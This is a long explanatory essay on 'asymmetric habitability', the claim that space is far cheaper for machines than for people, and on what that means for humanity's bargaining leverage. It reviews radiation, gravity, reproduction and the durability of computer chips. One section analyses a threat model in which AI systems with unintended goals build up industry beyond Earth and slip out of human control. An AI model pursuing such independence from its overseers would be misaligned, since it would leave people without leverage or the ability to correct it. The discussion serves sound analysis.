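# Asymmetric habitability and long-run human bargaining power

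## What asymmetric habitability means and why it might matter for bargaining

A place has asymmetric habitability if keeping machines at work there costs far less than keeping people alive. Most of the solar system and much of the ocean floor have it today. In the long run, artificial intelligence (AI) and robots may do most of the world's production, and much of that production may move to places where few people can afford to be. People on Earth could then become unnecessary to that industry and unable to interfere with it. Either change would weaken their bargaining power.

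The term "asymmetric habitability" has no settled use yet. The closest published statement of the idea is in Potapov's (2026) *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, a paper on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have reason to fight people. Potapov argues that a machine civilization doesn't need Earth-like conditions, and that the best niches for people and for machines need not coincide. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) contrasts a human colony, which has to carry life support, medicine, heavy shielding and some form of government, with machine "seeds", which can be small and slow, can lie dormant for very long periods, and can fail in large numbers without ruining the project.

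We can compare how habitable a place is for people and for machines by the mass, energy and money needed to keep one person alive, or one machine running, there for a year. High requirements don't necessarily keep people out, because people sometimes choose to meet them. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) describes machines as "far ahead of us" in using the resources of space, but it also takes seriously the planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth's view that the whole biosphere could eventually extend beyond Earth.

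### Four places on one scale

Deserts are nearly as habitable for people as for machines. Millions of people live in them, because piped water and air conditioning are cheap compared with what a person can earn there, and heat and dust cause problems for machines too. The deep seabed favors machines much more. Cables and remotely operated vehicles work under several kilometers of water, while people visit only for a few hours at a time in thick-walled submersibles. But a ship can reach a broken machine there within days or weeks, so people on the surface keep a good deal of control over what happens below.

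Low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometers overhead, is the only place off the planet where people live now, so only it has a long record of both costs. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, puts NASA's spending on the International Space Station at about $3 billion a year, some 60 percent of it for carrying crew and cargo. The station houses up to seven people, according to GAO's *The Next Outpost* (2026), which makes roughly $430 million per resident per year. This average covers the whole laboratory, including its research, but omits what the other partner countries pay. Adding one more guest costs less. NASA's 2019 price list for private astronauts, as SpaceNews reported, came to $33,750 a day for life support, food, air and other supplies, or about $12 million a year, excluding the flight. NASA later raised its charges steeply, adding $5.2 million per person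 for the station crew's time.

Mass gives a cruder comparison that depends less on accounting. The station weighs about 420 tonnes and its solar arrays supply 215 kilowatts, according to SpaceNexus' *Space Station Tracker* (2026), so each resident has some 60 tonnes of station and 31 kilowatts. The 11,177 working satellites of Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, together weigh 6,276 tonnes, according to the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's *Satellite statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages, 2026). That is 0.56 tonnes each, about a hundredth of the station's mass per resident. This ratio overstates the satellites' advantage, because SpaceX designs them to last only about five years. If each mass is spread over its service life, five years for a satellite and thirty for the station, the station's mass per resident is about eighteen times a satellite's, not counting any food, water or spare parts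 for the crew.

Satellites also far outnumber people in orbit. McDowell's catalog for November 26, 2026 has about 16,270 active satellites in low Earth orbit. *Who's Aboard the ISS Right Now* (2026) lists seven people on the International Space Station two weeks earlier. Xinhua's *Shenzhou-24 astronauts, including first foreigner, enter China's Tiangong space station* (2026) reports six people on Tiangong during a crew handover on November 25, three of whom were to stay on. Outside handovers, there are about 1,600 active satellites for every person. (ESA (2026) gives a slightly lower count of about 15,800 functioning satellites in all orbits, against McDowell's 17,316.) But most of these satellites relay signals or take pictures, which nobody would send a person to do, so the ratio reflects what customers want from orbit as well as what it costs to stay there.

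The asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, is at the far end. The farthest anyone has traveled from Earth is about 252,756 miles, on the Artemis II flight around the Moon in April (NASA 2026). The belt is never closer than about 100 million miles, roughly 400 times as far. Robotic spacecraft have crossed it many times, and NASA's Dawn spent years orbiting two of its largest bodies. The cost of supporting a person there is highly uncertain because no one has ever done it.

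Even a very high support cost can be worth paying if the person does something a machine cannot, so a cost gap pushes people out of a line of work only when machines can do that work too. According to *Applied Astrobiology* (2025), human scientists on Mars, with laboratories and robotic help, could settle whether the planet ever had life because people are so good at combining information from different sources. That advantage lasts as long as robots lack the skill.

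### Leverage and the disagreement point

The rest of the argument uses a few terms from bargaining theory, which a simple sale can explain. Suppose a baker takes in $10,000 a month from bread, before paying for flour, and a miller can produce that flour for $4,000. Any price between those two figures leaves both better off than no sale, and they have $6,000 to divide. Each person's disagreement point is what they would be left with if the talks failed. If the baker can get no other flour and the miller has no other customer, both disagreement points are zero, and an even split of the gain puts the price at $7,000.

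Then a second mill opens and offers the same flour for $5,000. The baker can now buy there and still make $5,000, so only $1,000 of the gain depends on a deal with the first miller. If they split that evenly, the baker gets $5,500 and the miller gets $500. The first miller negotiates as well as before but has lost leverage. Leverage is whatever one party can withhold from another, or the harm it can impose, if they fail to agree.

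Imposing a cost works differently from withholding flour. Suppose the miller also owns the road to the bakery, and closing it would cost the baker $2,000 a month. The baker's disagreement point falls to $3,000. The two split the $3,000 gain from a deal evenly, so the baker ends up with $4,500. The baker accepts because $4,500 is better than $3,000, but would be making $5,000 if the miller had never existed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds a formal model on this point. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, so a peaceful and efficient agreement can leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met.

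Finally, the baker buys a small mill that grinds as cheaply as the miller's and moves to a street the miller does not own. The miller can no longer withhold anything the baker needs or close the baker's road, so the baker would give the miller something only out of goodwill.

In everyday speech, "bargaining power" covers all of this. Mohseni uses it more narrowly, for advantages such as patience and speed that tilt the split once the disagreement points are fixed. For example, a baker who can wait longer than the miller might get 70 percent of the gain instead of half. The worry about space is mainly about leverage. Humanity would be in the position of the miller, and an industry beyond Earth would be in the position of the baker who has bought a mill and moved away.

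### The argument in six premises

1. People are costly to keep beyond Earth.
2. Machines are not.
3. Most of the energy and matter that industry could use lies beyond Earth.
4. Industry there can become independent of Earth.
5. People's control over a place weakens when none of them are present.
6. A party that nobody needs, and that can impose no costs, keeps only what others choose to give it.

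The conclusion is that if most industry ends up beyond Earth, what people get from it, and perhaps how much they keep of what they already have, will depend on the goodwill of whoever runs it. This is a claim about people's leverage, not a prediction that they will be poor or attacked, since whoever runs the industry may still treat them generously or ignore them.

The evidence on the first premise comes from medical records and budgets. Figures from orbit support it for today's stations, but they are weak evidence about a large settlement that recycles its own air and water. Cheaper rockets alone would not close the gap. Even if transport to the International Space Station were free, NASA would still spend about $170 million per resident, and free transport would also reduce the cost of using machines. The evidence on the second premise is engineering data on how long hardware lasts and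 who repairs it. Satellites look cheap partly because their owners replace them from Earth instead of repairing them, an approach that would work poorly for a mine in the asteroid belt.

Astronomy nearly settles the third premise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts Earth's share of the Sun's output at around two-billionths, and a geometric calculation puts it lower, at about one part in two billion. Many materials that are scarce on Earth are far more abundant in asteroids and on other worlds. The doubtful word in the premise is "could", because industry can't use sunlight without equipment to catch it, and the premise includes no reason why anyone would pay for that equipment.

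Some companies do intend to pay. Ivliev reports that SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced a joint chip factory in Texas in March 2026, with a target of one terawatt of AI computing capacity a year, about 80 percent of it for use in orbit. In June, ahead of a filing for up to a million satellites, SpaceX presented one whose computers would draw about 120 kilowatts, more than half of what the space station's arrays supply. Ivliev treats these targets as commercial ambitions, not proven engineering. The machines would also be made in Texas, which leads to the fourth premise, the one with the least evidence.

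The relevant measure is industrial closure, the share by mass of the inputs an industry needs to copy itself that it can produce locally. Potapov expects closure to rise in stages. Early operations would get their bulk material from local rock and ice but import precision components, special tools and replacement parts. Those imports would shrink later. Potapov thinks an autonomous industrial base on Mars could be feasible within several decades to a century, given much better robots and planning. Nobody has built even a small version of one. Ivliev describes current work on using local resources and on assembly in space as early precursors.

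Independence from Earth differs from independence from people, and it is easy to confuse the two when moving between this premise and the last one. A lunar factory that imports its chips depends on Earth, but if automated plants make those chips, it depends on people only insofar as people control the plants. Conversely, an industry could stop needing human labor while remaining entirely on Earth. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes a related objection that there may be so much room for growth on Earth that one actor could gain a decisive advantage without going to space at all. If so, automation alone ends the need for people. Distance would also take away the other kind of leverage, because people can cut the power to a data center in Texas but cannot easily do the same in the asteroid belt.

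The fifth premise therefore matters more than it first seems to. The evidence on it comes from running distant machines, the history of inspections and law. Some of it counts against the argument, since operators on the ground control thousands of satellites that no person has ever visited in orbit. Physical presence may not even require a body. *OuterSpace and AI*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes people extending themselves into space through robotic avatars. However, Potapov points out that long robotic missions tend to need more autonomy and looser real-time supervision, so people gradually lose control for practical reasons, without any revolt. Radio signals reach low Earth orbit in a fraction of a second but take many minutes to reach the asteroid belt, so a good record of controlling satellites is only modest evidence about controlling machines in the belt.

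The sixth premise is close to a matter of logic, and theorists test it by building models and looking for exceptions. The obvious exception is goodwill, which the premise's wording already allows for. History can also help test it, and Mohseni cites the collapse in the number of horses and mules in the United States once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them.

### Two versions of the worry

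The argument leaves open who "whoever runs it" is. In one version, it is the AI systems themselves, pursuing their own goals. Mohseni makes no claim about the inner workings of such systems, assuming only that they behave as if they had goals, which may differ from the ones their developers intended. The outcome for people then depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system gives weight to human interests for their own sake. In Mohseni's model, people who have lost both kinds of leverage stay as well off as they were before AI only if the AI is aligned with them. Potapov also has this version in mind but is more hopeful, arguing that a system that can build up its independence elsewhere has less reason to fight for control of Earth and good reason to cooperate while it still needs supplies.

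In the other version, the machines obey their owners, and most people must bargain with the few who give the orders. Mohseni's model also covers this case if the second party is the people who control the AI and alignment is how much they care about everyone else. This situation can arise without force. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a nation or company that took the resources of space first could turn a temporary technical lead into utter dominance without military action or making others poorer in absolute terms.

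The two versions call for different remedies. Better alignment would ease the conflict with AI systems, but machines that obey their owners perfectly could worsen the conflict among people, because the owners would no longer need the consent of workers or soldiers. The fifth premise is also weaker when the other party is human. Owners of mines in the asteroid belt would almost certainly live on Earth, because the belt is much less habitable for humans than for machines. A government on Earth can tax, sue or arrest those owners, whereas an AI system whose hardware is all in the belt has nothing on Earth for a court to seize.

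## What keeps people from living beyond Earth

People have visited the Moon and worked in orbit for a year at a time, but nobody has raised a child anywhere except on Earth. Surviving a visit, working for years and raising healthy children over generations are separate thresholds, and there is much less evidence that people can meet each one than the one before it. Each also affects leverage differently. Visitors can inspect a distant plant, while a resident workforce can run it or refuse to, and a population that renews itself would keep people there even if Earth stopped sending them.

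Twelve people have walked on the Moon, and none stayed much longer than three days. By November 2025, successive crews had kept the International Space Station occupied for 25 years, according to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), a study of settlement from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The longest single flight is still Valeri Polyakov's 437 days on the Russian station Mir, completed in 1995.

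### Radiation

Two kinds of radiation reach a crew outside Earth's magnetic field. Galactic cosmic rays are fast atomic nuclei, mostly protons, that arrive all the time from beyond the solar system. Solar particle events are bursts from the Sun that last hours or days and can raise the dose rate 100- to 1,000-fold, according to Holden (2025), in *Spaceborne and spaceborn*, a review of pregnancy in interplanetary flight. Holden estimates that about 40 cosmic-ray particles a year would cross an area the size of one cell, perhaps one of them heavier than helium. (They damage electronics too.)

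NASA's Curiosity rover carried a radiation detector to Mars and switched it on during the flight. It recorded an average of 1.8 millisieverts a day from cosmic rays, according to NASA JPL. A sievert measures radiation dose weighted by the harm it does to living tissue, and a millisievert is a thousandth of that. On the surface, where the planet blocks half the sky and the thin air stops a little more, the rate fell to about 0.64. The reference mission in NASA JPL's *Radiation Exposure Comparisons with Mars Trip Calculation* has 180 days of travel each way and 500 days on Mars, which gives this total:

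| Stage | Days | Millisieverts per day | Dose in millisieverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight to Mars | 180 | 1.8 | 324 |
| Stay on the surface | 500 | 0.64 | 320 |
| Flight home | 180 | 1.8 | 324 |
| Whole mission | 860 | | 968 |

Other estimates are close. Turyshev estimates 980 millisieverts, and Scientific American's *Radiation on Mars "Manageable" for Manned Mission, Curiosity Rover Reveals* reported 1,010. According to *Nowcasting Solar Energetic Particle Events for Mars Missions* (2025), NASA limits astronauts of any age or sex to 600 millisieverts over their careers. One trip would exceed that limit by about 60 percent.

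The limit is a judgment about acceptable risk, and space agencies disagree about it. A dose of 1 sievert spread over time raises the risk of fatal cancer by about 5 percentage points. By that ratio, NASA's dose limit corresponds to an increase of 3 points, which the agency formerly used as its limit. The European Space Agency generally allows 1 sievert, so the same mission could count as "manageable" under its rules. The ratio is uncertain because it comes largely from survivors of nuclear explosions, and Holden warns that limits based on gamma rays can't simply be applied to fast, heavy nuclei. A detector also can't measure how much radiation reaches the liver or the bone marrow. *Effective dose equivalent estimation for humans on Mars* (Ralha, Teles and colleagues, 2024) estimated organ doses with a computer model that was checked against two months of Curiosity's readings.

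A crew could reduce its total radiation dose. Halving the travel time would save 324 millisieverts and leave the mission only slightly over NASA's limit, and sleeping under soil on Mars would take it well below. Protection in flight is harder because the ship has to carry it. A shelter against a large solar storm may weigh up to tens of tons, according to *A First-Order Assessment of Permanent Magnet Deflection for Space Radiation Protection* (2026). Superconducting magnets could deflect particles instead, but they need constant cooling to very low temperatures. Permanent magnets need no power, but their fields are weak and cover little space.

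A resident would receive a much higher radiation dose. Someone living on the open surface of Mars would take in about 234 millisieverts a year. Counting the dose from the flight out, they would pass NASA's career limit after about 14 months on the surface. Over 80 years there, the dose would come to nearly 19 sieverts, so residents would have to live under cover. Turyshev calculates that limiting their dose from cosmic rays to 10 millisieverts a year, about four times the average natural background on Earth, would take 6.3 tonnes of soil on every square meter of roof, a layer roughly four meters deep. That comes to 157 tonnes for each resident's share of homes, clinics and workplaces. Machines laying 100 tonnes a day would take 4.3 years to cover a town of 1,000.

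That is a lot of soil but not an outlandish amount, since the largest mining trucks on Earth carry over 300 tonnes in one load. The same dose target creates a harder problem for work, because it allows each resident only 272 hours outside per year and a full-time outdoor job takes 2,000. Even in a thriving town on Mars, machines would probably do most of the outdoor work.

### How much gravity is enough

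Soil can stop radiation but can't replace missing gravity. Crews on the station exercise about two hours a day to slow the loss of bone and muscle, but this only partly works. In one study that Turyshev cites, nine of 17 astronauts had not fully regained their shinbone density a year after landing. On Earth, gravity also keeps blood pressure lower in the head than at the heart. In orbit that difference disappears, and fluid moves upward. In another study, six of 11 astronauts had blood standing still or flowing backward in a neck vein after about 50 days, and one had a clot. In a third group, also of 11, the eyeballs were 0.08 millimeters shorter after about six months in orbit, and most of that change remained a year later. Turyshev cautions that this doesn't mean every astronaut loses useful vision.

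Spaceflight also changes the brain. Heather McGregor and colleagues (2023) scanned 30 astronauts before and after flight and found that the brain's fluid-filled ventricles grew more on six-month missions than on two-week ones. The ventricles seemed to need about three years to recover. NASA's Twins Study (2019) compared Scott Kelly, who spent 340 days on the station, with his twin brother Mark, who stayed on Earth. More than 90 percent of the genes whose activity changed in flight had returned to normal six months after landing. Kelly's telomeres, the caps that protect the ends of chromosomes, lengthened in orbit and shortened quickly afterward, and he was slower and less accurate on mental tests after he returned. Because the study compared only two people, researchers can't tell which changes were caused by spaceflight and which were peculiar to Kelly.

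All of this concerns weightlessness. The Moon has 17 percent of Earth's gravity and Mars has 38 percent, and the only human experience of living at either level is three days on the Moon. The best substitute is a Japanese centrifuge on the station that spins mice in their cages. In its first mission, 12 male mice spent 35 days in orbit, some floating and some spun at Earth's gravity (1 *g*). Only the floating mice lost bone density and muscle, according to *Development of new experimental platform ‘MARS’*. Both groups experienced the same launch and radiation, so the lack of gravity caused the damage.

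Later missions tested gravity levels in between. Lunar gravity kept the mice's calf muscles from shrinking but did not stop slow fibers that resist fatigue from turning into fast ones that tire easily, as *Lunar gravity prevents skeletal muscle atrophy but not myofiber type shift* reports. Bone fared worse, and after 25 or 26 days the mice had 28 to 30 percent less spongy bone near the knee than mice on the ground, according to Turyshev.

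In March 2026, Tsuji, Fujita and colleagues reported the most useful result, in *0.33g mitigates muscle atrophy while 0.67g preserves muscle function*. They kept 24 male mice in space for about four weeks, either weightless or at 0.33, 0.67 or 1 *g*. At 0.33 *g*, the fibers of the soleus, a calf muscle that works against gravity, stayed nearly as thick, but the muscle lost weight, some of its fibers changed type, and the mice's forelimb grip weakened. At 0.67 *g*, the mice kept their grip strength and fiber types. Artificial gravity also reduced the changes in gene activity in retina and optic nerve tissue from the same flight, according to *Artificial Gravity Attenuates the Transcriptomic Response to Spaceflight*.

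Nobody has tested Mars's gravity, 0.38 *g*, which falls between the level that failed (0.33 *g*) and the level that worked (0.67 *g*), and is much nearer to the one that failed. Each group had only five or six mice, all male. The 0.33 *g* mice also floated for 29 hours between the end of spinning and their return, against about 10 hours for the 0.67 *g* mice, which could account for a little of the difference. And a month-long study of muscle in mice is weak evidence about what happens to human bone over forty years.

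### Reproduction

Ruden and Rappolee (2024) point out in *Effects of gravity, microgravity or microgravity simulation on early mouse embryogenesis* that no mammal has gone from conception to adulthood in space. Researchers have tested parts of that process separately, but those parts do not yet form a continuous sequence.

Mouse sperm stores well in orbit. A Japanese team kept freeze-dried sperm on the International Space Station for up to five years and ten months, then produced 168 pups from it on Earth (The Japan Times, 2021). After X-raying more samples, the team predicted that sperm could stay viable on the station for more than 200 years (*Healthy mouse pups born from freeze-dried space sperm*, Astronomy, 2021). *Germline transmission of cryopreserved mouse spermatogonial stem cells* reports that frozen sperm-producing stem cells also yielded offspring after six months in orbit. Live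 males seem to recover from spaceflight too. In *Male mice, caged in the International Space Station for 35 days* (2019), Matsumura, Noda and colleagues bred males after their return to Earth and got healthy young.

Embryos are more delicate. *Development of mouse preimplantation embryos in space* describes a 2016 experiment in which a Chinese satellite carried 3,400 two-cell mouse embryos for 64 hours. Some became blastocysts, the hollow balls of about a hundred cells that implant in the womb, but fewer did so than on Earth, and their DNA had many breaks. The team blamed radiation, because a low dose on the ground produced similar defects.

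Wakayama, Kikuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of microgravity on mammalian embryo development*, had astronauts thaw 720 frozen embryos on the station and culture them for four days, half of them weightless and half in a centrifuge at 1 *g*. Another 360 stayed on Earth. Of the embryos recovered, 61 percent became blastocysts on Earth, 31 percent in the station's centrifuge and 24 percent in weightlessness. The difference between the two groups in orbit was not statistically significant, so something other than gravity did most of the harm. Bacteria had got into the cultures, and the astronauts may not have washed out all the toxic antifreeze. But the two groups in orbit produced only 19 and 17 blastocysts, so the experiment could have missed a sizable effect of gravity. Three of 12 weightless blastocysts had stray clusters of the cells that form the fetus, which can lead to twins, compared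 with 7 percent of a larger sample on the ground.

The two experiments gave conflicting results on DNA damage. The station embryos showed no extra damage, although they received about ten times as much radiation as the embryos in the other experiment. Ruden and Rappolee doubt that either dose was large enough to explain the poor survival, because it takes at least 300 milligrays (a measure of absorbed energy) to kill half of all two-cell mouse embryos, and the station embryos received about four.

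A blastocyst also represents only the first few days of a pregnancy. In 2000 Ronco and Alberts reported on rats that conceived on Earth, spent nine or 11 days of their pregnancy in space, and landed shortly before they were due. According to Ruden and Rappolee, these rats had twice as many contractions of the main kind as rats on the ground, but their litters were normal in number and weight. The one attempt to let rats mate in orbit put two males with five females on a Soviet satellite. According to *Reproduction and the Early Development of Vertebrates in Space*, two females later showed signs of early pregnancy and none gave birth, but none of the rats in the ground control became pregnant either.

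Research on reproduction in space has picked up again in the past year. Four mice spent two weeks on China's Tiangong station in the fall of 2025, and one female conceived after her return and had litters of nine, ten and nine, according to Xinhua's *China's "space mouse" Births Third Healthy Litter* (2026). That is only one mouse, and the results of a longer flight were less encouraging. Females that spent 42 days in orbit could still become pregnant within days of landing, but their daughters had fewer litters and pups, and their granddaughters had smaller reserves of eggs, according to Turyshev. In June, Chinese researchers brought back the first one-cell embryos cultured in orbit. SIAT, the Shenzhen institute that ran the experiment, says in *Chinese Scientists Recover Embryo Samples from Space Station for Reproduction Study* (2026) that the analysis has yet to be done. Later missions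 may try to have mice mate, give birth and raise their young entirely in space, SpaceWar reported.

There is almost no human evidence on how spaceflight affects reproduction. *Long-term space missions' effects on the human organism* repeats a warning that a woman could lose up to half her egg reserve on a flight to Mars. But *The effect of space travel on human reproductive health*, a systematic review, found no original data on astronauts' reproductive capacity or age at menopause that could test such a claim.

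Holden treats pregnancy as a chain of about ten stages, each with its own probability of success. On Earth, about 30 percent of fertilizations end in a live birth. If conditions in space cut the chance of success at each of ten stages by 5 percent, that share would fall to about 18 percent. Holden expects cosmic rays to cause more failed implantations and premature labor, and thinks a healthy birth would be possible but less likely. Harm to the brain might not show for years, because the brain keeps developing long after birth. A single healthy baby would prove that birth in space is possible but would provide very little evidence about its safety. Turyshev calculates that even 300 births without a given defect would not rule out a true rate of up to 1 percent.

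### Air, water and food

A person uses about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen, 0.62 kilograms of dry food and 4 kilograms of water a day, or two tonnes a year in total, on Turyshev's figures. The International Space Station recovers about 98 percent of the water it collects, which cuts each person's yearly need for new water from 1,460 kilograms to 29. But that rate applies only to water, and each astronaut still needs more than a tonne of food, water and other supplies from Earth every year, according to Wordsworth in *The Future Of Space Is More Than Human*.

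Oxygen is harder to recycle than water. The station gets oxygen by splitting water, which leaves hydrogen. A reactor can combine the hydrogen with exhaled carbon dioxide to make methane and new water. Each molecule of carbon dioxide requires four of hydrogen, but splitting enough water to make one molecule of oxygen yields only two. If the crew vents the methane, this method can recover at most about half the oxygen. Breaking down the methane would recover more hydrogen, but it would also require more power and maintenance and cause more fouling.

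Failures also leave little time to respond. In a sealed habitat with 100 cubic meters of air per person, carbon dioxide would rise through its normal control range in about 16 hours if the scrubbers stopped. By contrast, operators can often take months to decide what to do about a satellite with a failed component. Medical supplies last longer than the air would, but they also expire. Of 91 medicines on the station with known shelf lives, 54 last three years at most, and the cartridges for its portable blood analyzer last six months.

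Plants could in principle recycle most of what a crew uses, and three large trials have sealed people in with them. BIOS-3, in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, held crews of up to three for as long as six months in the 1970s. Algae and crops renewed their air and supplied part of their food, and the rest was brought in from outside. At Lunar Palace 1 in Beijing, eight volunteers took turns in two groups of four for 370 days in 2017 and 2018, and the organizers reported recycling about 98 percent of the material.

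Biosphere 2 was far larger and did worse. From 1991, eight people spent two years sealed inside a glass enclosure in Arizona that covered more than three acres and included a rainforest and a coral reef. Microbes in the rich soil consumed oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and bare concrete absorbed much of the resulting carbon dioxide, so the plants could not turn it back into oxygen. Oxygen fell from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent, and the managers had to pump more in. Wordsworth also mentions conflicts within the group and a lack of scientific rigor. The smaller, simpler systems probably worked better because their designers could control each flow directly. All three trials had Earth's gravity and outside electricity, and the people inside could walk out into breathable air.

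Turyshev offers a better guide than the space station to what a town would need per person. In a settlement of 1,000, each resident would need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment a year to replace what wears out and allow for 1 percent growth. The site would use 11.8 megawatts of electricity, or 19.5 if it made that equipment itself. That is 12 to 20 kilowatts per resident, compared with 31 kilowatts of solar arrays per resident on the space station. Scale and recycling reduce what each person needs, but ten residents would still use about as much electricity as one of the computing satellites that SpaceX has proposed.

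### Rotating habitats, altered bodies and exported ecosystems

A rotating habitat could substitute for gravity without any new physics. Its floor would push on people's feet with an acceleration equal to the radius times the square of the rotation rate. Matching Earth's gravity takes a radius of 224 meters at two turns a minute, or 56 meters at four. Faster spin makes people dizzy when they turn their heads, although they can adapt. Four aviators once lived for 12 days in a room turning ten times a minute. Turyshev considers two to four turns a minute a credible range to test, but there is no evidence yet on lifelong comfort or on children.

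A rotating habitat also doesn't have to be enormous. A steel cylinder with a 224-meter radius and a length of 500 meters would weigh about 670,000 tonnes, mostly because of the steel needed to hold in its air. Two 100-tonne modules joined by cables could instead circle each other at the same radius. Together the modules would weigh less than half as much as the space station, and the cables would add under two tonnes before any safety margin. Spinning up the pair would take about 61 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car's battery holds. These figures are idealized, and engineers would still have to work out docking, repairs and radiation shielding. A centrifuge on Mars could also add to the local gravity, but at two turns a minute it would need a 207-meter radius and a floor banked at 68 degrees.

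Altering human bodies is much more speculative. In 2016 Takuma Hashimoto and colleagues gave cultured human cells a gene from the tardigrade, a hardy microscopic animal, and reduced X-ray damage to their DNA by about 40 percent. Protecting a whole person would be much harder. *A systematic review of microgravity on reproductive systems* (Lung, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses milder measures such as antioxidants and radioprotective drugs. Turyshev regards inherited changes for low gravity or broad radiation resistance as unproven and leaves them out of near-term plans. Relying on natural selection instead would be cruel, because it works only when some people have fewer surviving children than others.

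Wordsworth proposes moving whole ecosystems into space, rather than only people kept alive by machines. The first step would be closed ecosystems on the Moon, Mars or icy asteroids, in habitats that industry builds or that organisms grow from local materials. The strongest argument for this is that living things already gather raw materials and use them to repair and copy themselves, which no machine in space has done. If habitats could grow and repair themselves, the cost of supporting a person in space might fall substantially, which would reduce asymmetric habitability.

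Wordsworth uses ecological footprints to illustrate the difficulty. A person in an industrialized country typically uses 3 to 10 hectares of land. That overstates what survival requires, because it covers everything the person consumes and assumes ordinary farms and forests. Turyshev allows 50 square meters of crops per resident, about a six-hundredth of the lower figure. But ecosystems need protection too, and extending the soil roof over the crops would triple its area and lengthen the work from 4.3 years to about 13, unless plants need less cover. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that the essay passes over the biological difficulties, and that people have not settled even the shallow seas. The objection is fair, within limits. A forest under a dome would help with air and food, but it would leave the people inside it at Martian gravity.

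### Physical limits, costs and unknowns

A few of these limits are physical. People will always need pressurized air, oxygen, and either heavy shielding or another way to deflect cosmic rays. People on Mars can't get urgent help from Earth, because a message takes 3 to 22 minutes each way. None of this rules out settlement, and Wordsworth is right that the solar system has enough energy and raw material for life. But machines don't need air or food, so supporting people will cost more than supporting machines however good the engineering becomes.

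Most of the other obstacles are the costs of soil roofs, spinning modules, recycling plants and spare parts. Robots could lower these costs considerably, because the machines that would build mines and factories could also build homes. Ivliev reports an annual target of one terawatt of computing capacity, which would be enough power for 50 million residents at 20 kilowatts each. An industry of that size could afford to support a large human population, but would do so only if its owners saw a reason to pay for it.

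Nobody knows whether Martian gravity can maintain an adult skeleton for forty years or let a fetus and then a child develop normally, or what a lifetime of low-dose cosmic rays does to the body. If partial gravity is enough, settling planets becomes much cheaper. If not, families would have to live in rotating habitats, and only adults on temporary postings would live on the surfaces of the Moon and Mars. Better robots would build laboratories faster, but studies of child development would still take as long as children take to grow. Adults who accept the risk for themselves also can't consent on a child's behalf. Turyshev considers controlled-gravity experiments and habitats that can recover from failures credible within 10 to 20 years, but gives no date for a population that could carry on without Earth.

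## What machines can and cannot endure beyond Earth

A few machines have worked in space for many years. NASA designed the rover Opportunity for 90 days on Mars, and it lasted more than 14 years. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, was still sending data over 45 years later. But engineers built these machines by hand, at great expense, with slow and rugged computers. An industry beyond Earth would need large numbers of cheap machines with fast chips, and there is much less evidence about how long such machines would last.

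### Radiation and chips

Over years, radiation builds up electric charge in a chip's insulating layers until its transistors leak current or fail. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads, and 100 rads make one gray. A single particle can also flip a stored bit from zero to one, crash the computer or, more rarely, start a short circuit that burns out the chip.

Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, tested Google's Trillium TPU, an AI chip, by running it in a proton beam. They expected a shielded chip in a low, permanently sunlit orbit to receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over a five-year life. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads. The accumulated dose caused no permanent failures, even at 15,000 rads, the most they gave any one chip. That dose would kill a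 person who received it all at once, since it is roughly 30 times the dose that kills half of those exposed.

Bit flips were more of a problem. The chip made an undetected error about once every 17 rads, which would mean about nine a year in orbit. If it answered one query a second, around one answer in 3 million would be affected, which hardly matters for most uses. Training a large model is different, because thousands of chips work on the same calculation for weeks. Among 10,000 chips, an undetected error would occur about every six minutes. Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won't Be In Space Anytime Soon* argues that one failure can disrupt a whole training run because the chips are so tightly coordinated. Google's team says the effect on training needs more study.

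These errors can be hard to notice. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, put a commercial chip running AI software in a proton beam. On nine occasions its outputs went wrong, but the program kept running, and the system log, a memory check and power readings all looked normal. All nine began when the beam also covered the memory and other circuits on the board, and none began under a narrower beam centered on the main chip. Testing a processor alone could therefore miss such faults.

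Manufacturers sell radiation-hardened chips, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for cheap computing in orbit because they are expensive and several generations behind. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends ordinary chips with several layers of protection, including error-correcting memory, duplicate runs of critical calculations and regular saving of progress. These protections use some computing power, but none requires a new invention.

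The radiation dose a chip receives depends heavily on its location. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026), a study from the research nonprofit Forethought, estimates that a shielded chip 800 kilometers up would receive 1,000 to 2,000 rads a year. Within one or two years, it would reach the dose at which Google's memory became unreliable. The total dose falls again farther from Earth, beyond the protons trapped in the planet's magnetic field. On its way to Mars, Curiosity's detector measured about 0.48 milligrays a day from cosmic rays, or about 18 rads a year. But a larger share of that dose comes from heavy nuclei, which are more likely to burn out a chip, and Google tested only with protons.

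### Waste heat

Space is cold, but a vacuum is also an excellent insulator. With no air or water to carry heat away, a machine can lose it only by giving off infrared light. A flat panel that radiates from both sides sheds

P/A = 2εσT⁴

watts per square meter. Here ε is the emissivity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the surface radiates, σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K (27°C) and an emissivity of 0.9, the panel sheds about 830 watts per square meter. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so one that used 100 megawatts would need about 120,000 square meters of panel, a square almost 350 meters on a side.

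Because the temperature is raised to the fourth power, a slightly hotter panel can be much smaller:

| Panel temperature | Watts shed per square meter | Square meters for 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 827 | 121,000 |
| 320 K (47°C) | 1,070 | 93,000 |
| 350 K (77°C) | 1,530 | 65,000 |
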